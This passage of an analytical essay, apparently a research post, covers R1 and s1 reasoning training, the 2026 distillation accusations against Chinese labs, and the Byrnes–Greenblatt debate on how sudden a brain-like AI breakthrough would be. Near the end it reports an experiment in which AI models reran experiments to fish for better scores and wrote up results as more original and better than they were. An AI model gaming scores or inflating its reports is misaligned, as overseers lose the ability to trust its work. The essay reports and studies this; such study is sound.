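The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. V3-Base solved 15.6% of AIME problems at the start, and a model with a 15.6% chance of solving a given problem will get at least one of 16 attempts right 93% of the time.

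Training penalized R1-Zero, like AlphaStar, for moving away from a reference model. AlphaStar's reference was a fixed model that imitated human players, but DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. The penalty therefore set no fixed limit on how far the rewards could move R1-Zero from its starting point.

After 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems. Its answers had grown much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" appeared five to seven times as often. This stage of training included no examples of a model checking its own work. However, V3-Base's training data had included a great deal of mathematics and code, some of it with written reasoning, and DeepSeek credits this data with supplying plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Early experiments with models of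 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME scores. DeepSeek also tried a tree search like AlphaGo's, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the network meant to score unfinished answers was hard to train.

R1-Zero's output mixed Chinese with English and was hard to read. To produce R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand conversational examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a larger collection and finished with more reinforcement learning. After the first fine-tuning, the model scored 59.0% on AIME. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1.

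The new method reproduced o1's skill at mathematics, but it could do little to supply facts that R1's base model had never learned. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, R1 answered 30.1% of the questions correctly and o1 answered 47.0%.

DeepSeek estimates that the GPU time for R1 cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The estimate leaves out earlier experiments on a smaller model and the training of V3, which DeepSeek had put at $5.6 million. The new method was cheap for a company that already owned a very capable pretrained model.

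### Passing the skill to smaller models

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 of these were correct solutions to reasoning problems, selected from the output of an intermediate version of R1. The rest covered writing, factual questions and other tasks. This was distillation from generated text, so the smaller models were not trained on the teacher's probabilities.

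The examples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek estimated that the GPU time to create them cost $10,000. The student models were trained on them for two or three passes, a total of at most 13 billion tokens, which is less than 0.1% of the 18 trillion used to pretrain the Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved in one attempt on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH-500), advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

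| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student from Qwen, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student from Qwen, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student from Llama, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student from Qwen, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student from Qwen, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
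| Student from Llama, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1, 671B | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student did better than GPT-4o at competition mathematics but much worse at science and programming. It scored less than nine percentage points above guessing on the science questions, which have four options each. All six students learned from the same examples, so the differences between them come from their size, their earlier knowledge and, for the two smallest, a base model specialised in mathematics.

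DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could reach the same level through reinforcement learning, without distillation. It trained Qwen2.5-32B this way for more than 10,000 steps, and the model scored 47.0% on AIME. The distilled student built on the same base model scored 72.6%, and it scored higher on every other test too. Even the 7-billion-parameter student did better on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter model trained without distillation.

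The comparison excludes the cost of making the teacher. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the more economical way to improve a small model, but that going beyond what existing models can do may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. It did not apply reinforcement learning to the students after distillation, though it expected that doing so would improve them considerably.

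### A thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get similar results. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write the reasoning and an answer for each. Then they removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They chose 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 fields, favouring those with long reasoning.

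Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours. That comes to around $14 at the price DeepSeek assumed for a similar chip, excluding the cost of generating and filtering the examples.

The researchers also made the finished model reason for longer. When the model would end its reasoning, the program suppresses the end marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the added "Wait" and found three.

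The next table compares models with 32 billion parameters.

| Reasoning training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, over 10,000 steps | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| s1's 1,000 examples | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1's 1,000 examples, plus "Wait" | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek's 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

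Training on a thousand examples from a stronger model worked about as well as training on millions of the student's own attempts. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek started from the base version of Qwen and s1 started from a version that already followed instructions. AIME also has only 30 problems, so the improvement from adding "Wait" was two more problems solved. But the models ranked in the same order on the other two tests.

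The student probably didn't learn much mathematics from those examples. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the solutions correct, and training on all 59,000 examples didn't substantially improve the results further. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained weights. On this view, the examples showed the student a patient, self-checking way of working that it could already carry out.

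That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's student was still far ahead on AIME. More examples or a better teacher may have helped. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a later version, s1.1, which replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's. Muennighoff and colleagues report that the change improved the results.

The low price of these transfers is a somewhat misleading guide to what a new learning algorithm would need. The student models could learn to reason from so little data because they had already been trained on trillions of tokens. A brain-like system with random weights would have no latent ability for a thousand examples to bring out.

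### How fast reasoning training spread

Other models besides R1 followed o1. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and a preview of QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, were available before the end of 2024. During 2025 the Korean company LG built a reasoning mode into EXAONE 4.0, which can also answer without it. Other groups fine-tuned open models on about 17,000 examples of reasoning from QwQ or R1.

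Hiding o1's reasoning did not prevent any of this. OpenAI had already disclosed that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked at scale, so competitors knew where to put their effort. They had the strong pretrained models, questions with known answers, and hardware for millions of attempts that the method also required. DeepSeek then published a full description and the model's weights, which made the method available to people who could not have developed it themselves. A learning algorithm that needed an unfamiliar kind of network might take longer to reproduce from a short announcement.

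### Did DeepSeek copy?

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after R1's release, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek had used distillation to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, and that it had detected new methods of evading its defences.

In the expanded version of its paper, DeepSeek states that it pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include text generated by OpenAI's models in the last phase of pretraining. But it acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. This kind of indirect learning can happen without anyone planning it, and it will affect any future system that trains on the web.

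The evidence suggests that the method does not require copying from another company's model. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used questions, answers and automatic checks, none of which have to come from such a model. DeepSeek also tried the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before anyone could have put o1's output on the web. The trained model solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Whether DeepSeek took data from American models anyway is a separate question, and this experiment has no bearing on it.

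In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, asserted that DeepSeek had trained R1 and V3 on data from American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), lists twelve models from which DeepSeek allegedly took data between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of the twelve, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after the original R1. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released in August and September 2025, after the period the advisory gives. The models released after R1 could have contributed to later versions of R1 and V3, but not to the original versions.

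### The accusations of 2026

The dispute soon extended beyond DeepSeek. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through technical records and, in some cases, with help from other companies that had seen the same activity.

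The three companies were mostly interested in the newest skills, such as programming, using tools and carrying out long tasks. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a list of criteria, to provide rewards for reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Some of the extracted material was tasks for another model to practise on. A frontier model can therefore supply questions and grading as well as solutions, which would help a new algorithm that learned better from practice than from imitation.

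Lawfare reports that Google made similar accusations that month, and Yusuf Mahmood, who testified to a House committee in April, adds xAI to the list. In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators about Alibaba, citing 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories and put the number of exchanges in one Alibaba operation at 151 million, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

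The advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the exchanges took place. Supporting it would require knowing how the Chinese models would perform without the extracted data, which a count of exchanges can't show. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are 150 times the number of examples s1 needed, but some of them may have been failed requests or never used for training. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* similarly notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

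### Replies from China

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the February accusations, and Alibaba did not answer a June request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's article, Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He calls distillation a common industry technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to kick away the ladder behind it.

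China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American charges in September, saying they had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The Chinese government also warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

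A more detailed criticism, *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that Anthropic uses the phrase "distillation attack" for three different things: breaking contract terms, opening accounts under false identities, and passing on users' requests without telling them. The article suggests that the aim is to have American law treat training on a model's outputs as an offence in itself. It also points out that AI companies defend learning from other people's text when they need it, but object when others learn from theirs.

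The distinction is useful because fraud and the misuse of private data would be wrong even if no one trained a model. But Huxiu also harshly criticizes the founders of the Chinese companies, whom it considers naive for treating a geopolitical risk as a commercial one. It says ByteDance had learned from the American campaign against its app TikTok and prohibited distillation.

### Contracts, law and product design

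American companies have so far relied heavily on their terms of service. Anthropic says the campaigns broke its terms and its regional restrictions, since it does not sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Such terms are weaker against a developer who never agreed to them, such as one who trains on conversations that a customer has published or sold. Martindale describes this second-hand trade as harder to stop than direct extraction. Open-weight models can come with much looser conditions. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets people use, change and sell what it covers.

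In April 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios wrote a memo on foreign distillation campaigns. According to ASIS International, he warned that the resulting products could appear to match American ones on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. The September advisory recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. These recommendations do not make training on a model's outputs illegal.

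OpenAI took an early precaution in product design by hiding o1's reasoning. Anthropic says it has built systems to detect attempts to extract reasoning, tightened its checks on some types of account, and started working on making outputs less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers.

It is unclear how well these measures can work. Companies can spot a campaign partly by its size and repetitiveness, but s1's training set was tiny. Altered answers may not spoil a student's training either, since s1 learned well from solutions that were wrong almost half the time. They could do more damage where the student needs to learn facts. They would also harm any legitimate customer the company wrongly suspected, who would have no way of knowing the answers had been changed.

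### Who can reach which knowledge

What a developer can borrow depends on how the owner of a model has made it available.

| | Open-weight model | Paid access to a closed model | Unreleased model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use it | Anyone with suitable hardware | Customers the owner accepts | The owner and anyone it chooses |
| Weights and internal states | Available | Not available | Available to the owner |
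| Probabilities for every token | Available | At the owner's discretion | Available to the owner |
| Raw reasoning | Available | Often hidden | Available to the owner |
| Can access end suddenly? | Not for copies already downloaded | Yes | Yes, for outsiders |

Open-weight models allow every kind of borrowing, including the reuse of weights, but they are behind the frontier. Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security. This figure only approximates the lag of open-weight models, because it covers Chinese models in general and averages over several years. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and remain some months behind the best closed ones.

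A seven-month delay hardly matters for much of what a new learning algorithm would need to learn. Grammar, common sense and most encyclopedia facts change little in that time, so the algorithm could learn them from an older model. The delay matters more for skills that models gained recently, such as long programming tasks, which may be why the campaigns Anthropic describes concentrated on them.

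Open weights do not always come with the safeguards of the original service. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of a set of risky questions, and a separate filter on the company's commercial service reduced this to 8.5%. People who download the weights have to add a filter themselves, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that further fine-tuning could remove the protections in the model. A developer who used R1 as a teacher would need to check its answers for dangerous content as well as errors.

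Paid access gives a developer newer knowledge, but mostly as text, and the owner or a government can cut it off. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. A project using one of them as a teacher would have lost it for nearly three weeks. It could have continued with text the teacher had already generated, but the teacher could not have corrected the student's new mistakes during that time. In October, an analysis on Lawfare described the government's new powers over such releases as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind them disclaims any licensing requirement.

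Unreleased models are the hardest to access for outside developers, who have to wait for a release and may then get only text. The owners can reuse the weights, read the raw reasoning and train a new model to match the full output probabilities. Anthropic says frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. How much of an advantage this access gives the owners depends partly on whether a new algorithm would need the newest knowledge or could start with what open models already contain.

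## Whether borrowed knowledge would make the breakthrough more sudden

Byrnes expects that a new algorithm could learn quickly from nothing, in which case access to existing models would matter little. In 2025 he described how an obscure project could go from unimpressive demonstrations to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in two years or less. By ASI he means an AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. His scenario involves no borrowed knowledge, so it is a good baseline for judging the effect of borrowing.

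### A breakthrough from random weights

Byrnes doesn't expect LLMs ever to reach ASI. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, found in the human cortex but missing from LLMs, and that companies compensate with huge amounts of computation and engineering. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and none has led to a simulation of much practical use. He guesses that someone will find the missing algorithm in 5 to 25 years.

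He estimates that a human-level AI running at human speed would need about one gaming GPU, even to train from random weights. He puts training at a thousandth of the computation that LLMs used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his figure is around 2 × 10²², a little more than OpenAI used to update the weights of its Dota 2 agent Rerun. In practice, he expects researchers to have made the algorithm run in parallel while it still looked unimportant, and then to train it on something like ten H100s in a couple of weeks.

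These numbers rest largely on Byrnes's views about which computations the brain performs. A commenter on his post objected that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, which would fill 100 terabytes at one byte each, while a gaming GPU has a few tens of gigabytes of memory. The objection depends on a synapse doing about as much as one parameter in a neural network, which nobody has established.

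Byrnes also expects little research to remain by the time anyone notices. He thinks getting from the first results that look impressive and relevant to general AI to ASI could take 0 to 30 person-years of work, over zero to two calendar years. At the low end, a single training run would produce those first results and then reach ASI, perhaps in the same week. By his account, the 2025 forecast *AI 2027* puts the work between the same two points at millions of person-years.

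Much depends on where that interval begins. LLMs can do a lot, and a new kind of system will attract little money or attention until it does something they can't. Byrnes therefore places most of the difficult work before the interval starts. He compares the new system to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. Once a system has human-level understanding, its developers can give it more neurons, run it faster, or make copies that share what they learn.

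The ASI he describes doesn't start out knowing everything. If its training had included nothing about cryptocurrency, it would spend a day reading and trying out code, and then understand the subject better than any human expert. Such a learner could consult existing text directly and would not need an LLM's weights.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, argues in reply to Byrnes that developers will have a poor version of the new algorithm before they have a good one. The poor version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, so it would first work on a very large cluster. He expects someone to use a large cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

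Greenblatt doesn't think a simple core implies quick development. He says the core of a modern LLM would fit in a 30-page guide, but it still took many years of research to reach today's models.

Borrowing is a large part of his reply. Developers could combine the poor version with an LLM, or train it on human data much as they train LLMs. He suspects that even a human brain would do better if someone could modify its algorithm and train it with 10²⁶ FLOP of imitation on the best available data. Either approach would make the new algorithm useful earlier, at a lower level of ability, so its progress would partly continue trends that people are already watching.

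He put the chance of a strong version of Byrnes's scenario at about 3%. In that version, a team with less than the equivalent of 32 H100s goes from unimpressive to ASI in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. He gave about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a new approach or a burst of better algorithms would cause a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress. Part of their disagreement is about how extreme the event would be, because Byrnes's own scenario allows up to two years and he would not be surprised if the project had somewhat more hardware.

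### Would imitation help a brain-like learner?

Byrnes replied that mixing in imitation would hold the new algorithm back. An LLM pretrained on examples of people responding to a situation in a certain way starts responding that way itself. But if Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she says "Huh?" and tries to work out what he means. Byrnes thinks a module in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would interfere with her learning. Predicting what Bob would say is useful to her, but that is predictive learning rather than imitation.

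Greenblatt considers this distinction less important than Byrnes does. LLMs get better at many kinds of tasks by training on miscellaneous program code, and he thinks people absorb skills in a similar way without consciously picturing anyone. Human data helps a learner through the human range of ability, whatever the process is called. He adds that LLMs benefit more from this process than people do, mostly because they receive far more data. He thinks it is enough that developers can find some way to use the data, even if the brain's algorithm can't use it directly.

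Greenblatt seems to be right on this point, partly for a reason Byrnes gives. An LLM is very good at predicting what people would say. A brain-like system could consult an LLM for such predictions, as Alice consults her idea of Bob, without copying the answers. Byrnes's example counts against building in a reflex to imitate, but not against borrowing the predictions.

Byrnes claims only that it will take little work to get from the first results that LLMs can't achieve to ASI. An imitative hybrid that turns out no better than an LLM wouldn't have produced those first results, so it wouldn't contradict his claim.

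This defence is weaker if borrowing works well. If a system started with an LLM's knowledge and learned slightly better than an LLM does, it would do something new almost immediately. The interval would then begin while the learning algorithm was still poor, and would include much of the work that Byrnes places before it. People would have more time to see what was coming, even if the date of ASI stayed the same.

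### How fast did Go programs pass human players?

Byrnes compares LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new algorithm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that this comparison suggests LLMs would first automate a good deal of human work, and the new algorithm would then overtake the best people over a year or two, with vast computing resources rather than as a project in a basement.

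He also tried to measure how quickly the system improved. Between hours 15 and 40 of one AlphaGo Zero run, the rating rose from about 2,400, the level of roughly the thousandth-best human player, to about 4,000, somewhat above the best. Total computation grew just under threefold over that period. If between 100,000 and a million people play Go, the gain is about 1.9 standard deviations of human ability, or nearly 4 for each tenfold increase in computation.

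A single run can make the climb look too fast, because a developer with less computation would have chosen a smaller network and a different training schedule. Allowing for this, Greenblatt estimates 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. A program would then need 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to strongly superhuman play at 7.5. For AIs that match the best people at broader work, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same climb would take

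$$10^{\,5.5/1.2} \approx 38{,}000$$

times as much computation. The AlphaZero comparison therefore can't settle the question by itself. The answer depends on which of these rates would apply to a brain-like algorithm, and nobody has one to measure.

Greenblatt also suspects that the original AlphaGo, which started from human games, passed through the human range considerably more slowly than AlphaGo Zero. He calls this a guess based on circumstantial evidence, and the two programs also differed in design. If he is right, AlphaGo is a small example of borrowed knowledge smoothing a transition, because it reached a human level earlier in the history of the field and then improved more gradually.

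### What would hold the algorithm back?

Byrnes challenges anyone who expects a smooth transition to name a bottleneck that would leave the new algorithm good enough to impress people, yet keep it short of ASI through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. He adds that once researchers understand the brain in outline, about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will help them with the details.

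Greenblatt thinks it would take time to get from an algorithm a thousand times less efficient than the brain to one that matches the brain. In the meantime, progress could depend on how fast developers can obtain more computing power. He thinks it possible but unlikely that the neuroscience literature would let developers work everything out at once.

Another commenter argued from evolution that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate improvements, because natural selection works by small steps that each have to be useful. If there are 20, researchers might find a few, build something like a general AI, and then need years to find the rest. A third commenter doubted that this follows, because someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though engineers originally developed it from simpler working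 engines.

Byrnes accepts that the parts may be useful separately. But he considers the cortex the essential one, and thinks LLM developers already know about the others and use them where they help. He therefore doubts that they would gain much by adding pieces of a half-understood brain to an LLM. The effect of borrowing depends on whether he is right, because if only the complete algorithm adds anything to an LLM, borrowed knowledge can't make the earlier stages useful.

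In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, Byrnes argues that changes to the core learning algorithm have made LLM training less than ten times as efficient since the transformer arrived in 2017–18. That is about 30% a year, much less than common estimates. He takes this as modest support for the view that researchers get close to the best efficiency soon after they start on a new approach.

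He relies heavily on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By removing individual innovations from small models, they could account for less than a factor of 10, and they estimated that untested innovations added less than another factor of 10. Most of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. In their experiments, transformers were about 6 times as efficient as the older LSTM networks at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷.

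A commenter on the first version of Byrnes's post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected that he leaves out the training that comes after pretraining. The commenter argued that reinforcement learning on checkable answers should count as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a much larger one trained without it. This is a good objection, since R1-Zero became far better at competition mathematics with no change of architecture, years after the transformer came into wide use. Large improvements to a new approach can evidently go undiscovered for a long time.

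Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that improvements that grow with scale are easier to notice in large experiments, which fits Greenblatt's expectation that the new algorithm will first work on a big cluster. But a delay can make the jump larger, because an algorithm that would triple efficiency today might multiply it by 100 if someone discovers it later and uses far more computation. Similarly, if nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have been far ahead of an LSTM from the start.

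It's unclear whether a brain-like algorithm would follow this pattern, because its supporters expect its advantage to be largest when data and computation are scarce. Byrnes names two differences from LLMs that would speed up the algorithm's development. Its abilities would not rely on training data, so developers could not spend years improving the data, and its experiments would be cheap and quick to repeat. Borrowing partly removes the first difference, because developers who fill a new system with an existing model's knowledge can keep improving what they put in. That would make progress after the breakthrough more gradual.

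### What borrowing might save

A rough calculation shows when borrowing would save enough money and time to matter. It is only an illustration, because nobody knows how much knowledge a new algorithm would need or what it would cost to transfer. Another comment under Byrnes's post, from 2025, estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP cost about $200,000. The commenter chose this amount as a rough guess at what a human brain performs in a lifetime. Suppose that the new algorithm needs a prior that would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the amount of imitation Greenblatt mentioned. In dollars, it would cost

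$$200{,}000 \times \frac{10^{26}}{3 \times 10^{23}} \approx 67 \text{ million}$$

If carrying over the same prior from an existing model takes 2% of that computation, it costs about $1.3 million. The SpikingBrain team estimated the 2% for its own conversion, which kept the same learning rule. The figure could be far off for a different learning algorithm, so the next table shows results for other values.

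| Share of the original computation | Cost | A case with a similar share of data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $67,000 | Teaching R1's reasoning to models already pretrained |
| 0.8% | $530,000 | SpikingBrain-7B, compared with Qwen2.5's full training |
| 2% | $1.3 million | SpikingBrain-7B, by its developers' estimate |
| 3.3% | $2.2 million | Pythia converted into Mamba |
| 33% | $22 million | Image classifiers learning from a teacher's outputs |
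| 100% | $67 million | Nothing saved |

The first four cases started with trained weights. If the new algorithm can't use such weights and has to learn from outputs, the fifth case is probably a better guide, and borrowing would save two-thirds of the money instead of 98%.

Time matters more than money for how sudden the breakthrough would be. At $2 per hour for an H100, the price DeepSeek assumed for a similar chip, $67 million buys about 33 million GPU-hours. The wait then depends on how many GPUs a project has:

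| H100s | Training the prior from scratch | Carrying it over for 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3.8 years | 4 weeks |
| 10,000 | 20 weeks | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 2 weeks | 7 hours |

A project will probably need several full runs before the system works well. If it makes $n$ runs one after another, the total time is roughly

$$T = R + \frac{n\,s\,F}{G}$$

where $R$ is the time spent on research between runs, $F$ is the computation for a new prior, $s$ is the share the project has to pay, and $G$ is the computation its hardware can do in a year. With a year of research and five runs, a group with 1,000 H100s would take 20 years without borrowing and about 1.4 years with it. A company with 100,000 would take 1.2 years without borrowing and just over 1 year with it. So borrowing speeds up a small project far more than a large one, and a small project is also the kind that outsiders are less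 likely to notice.

By Byrnes's numbers, this sort of borrowing would not be worth the money. Training his brain-like system from random weights takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, which costs about $13,000 at the same price per FLOP. Carrying over a prior for $1.3 million would cost a hundred times as much as letting the system learn from scratch by reading. Conversion would save money only if it took less than 0.02% of the original computation.

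The cost of training a prior from scratch is also falling. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to reach an existing level of ability will fall about 20-fold in the next year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 200. A 20-fold fall would cut the $67 million to $3.3 million, close to the cost of borrowing at 2%, so a project that waited a year would gain little by borrowing.

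Some of that decline may come from borrowing, since developers use strong models to write or select training material for new ones. Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2. Byrnes roughly divides that reduction into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the hardware, and 8 from better data. He also thinks most of the fall in the cost of running a model of a given quality comes from distilling large models into small ones.

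### Three effects on the transition

Borrowed knowledge could make the breakthrough more sudden by shortening the wait between a working algorithm and a highly capable system. But it could also make the breakthrough less sudden by making half-working versions useful earlier and reducing the size of the jump beyond what existing models can do.

The shorter wait would have the larger effect if the algorithm does nothing useful until it is nearly complete and then needs a large store of knowledge. Its developers could then take that knowledge from an open-weight model in weeks, instead of spending the years they had expected on training. If the algorithm needs no such store, as Byrnes expects, borrowing can save at most a few weeks of training, so his scenario is about as sudden either way.

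The breakthrough would be more gradual if the algorithm consists of parts that each improve an LLM, because each part would be useful before developers found the rest. For example, they might first find a way for a model to learn continually from its own work without forgetting. They would put it into their products at once, and customers and governments would see the effects. Greenblatt expects this kind of transition.

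Which of these is more likely depends partly on how much the new algorithm differs from today's. A very different one might be unable to use existing models' weights, and would then have to get knowledge from text or from a teacher model's outputs. But a half-working version would learn little from a library that a complete version could absorb in days. So the more the new algorithm differs from an LLM's, the less borrowing helps its early versions, and the more of the benefit comes all at once when the algorithm is complete.

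Existing models make the jump smaller because they have already raised the starting point. At the end of 2026, models do much of the software work at leading companies and have solved famous problems in mathematics. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A brain-like system that reached the level of a good programmer would have astonished people in 2020, but now it would have to do considerably more to make a difference. This effect would dominate if LLMs keep improving for years before anyone finds the new algorithm. In 2025 Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 65% that, if general AI arrives before 2035, LLMs will be the main route to AI that fully automates AI research. In that case, AI would already have transformed the world by the time the new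 algorithm arrived.

Byrnes doubts that a higher starting point would help much. He uses the term "free energy" for opportunities that a capable AI could exploit to gain power, such as poorly secured computers or profitable businesses that nobody has started. Weaker AIs would use up some of these, but he thinks ASI would find so many more that five years of mediocre AIs beforehand would make little difference. In his view, even if the transition had five steps, at least one would be big enough to overwhelm everything before it.

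His reply depends on how far the new system surpasses existing models. Knowledge from an LLM gives the system a better start but has little effect on how capable it eventually becomes, which depends on the learning algorithm. If it becomes as capable as Byrnes thinks, starting from a strong LLM would still leave a very large jump.

### Could existing models find the algorithm themselves?

The transition would also look different if LLMs discovered the new algorithm, because it would then be one more step, possibly a large one, in the automation of AI research. Byrnes expects LLMs to help only as research tools, like a programming library or a search engine. He adds that a larger role would matter little to him, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery.

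In 2025 he used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, to explain why a simple idea can take a long time to find. No one had proved it despite a million-dollar prize. An AI-assisted proof came in November 2026, which makes his low expectations of LLMs as researchers harder to defend. But a new learning algorithm has to be tested by training a model with it, sometimes for a long time, whereas a computer can check a proof step by step.

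In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested something closer to the task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models tried to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention they had never seen. SDPO trains a model by having it teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each of the two models had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access, and had to do everything from proposing ideas to analysing results.

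On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. Its method also slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared the two methods at equal training time and excluded improvements from outside the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from methods it had already learned. Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both models repeated almost identical runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups made the results look more original and better than they were, so a person would have to check everything.

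Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Both models had difficulty implementing the idea, even though they probably didn't have to come up with it themselves.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a more favourable picture because the models it tests don't have to do the programming. They directed research on eight unpublished problems, such as selecting pretraining data or predicting human preferences. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a fixed coding agent, Opus 4.8, carried them out on one H100. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of GPU time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions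 and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem.

Their main measure is the ratio

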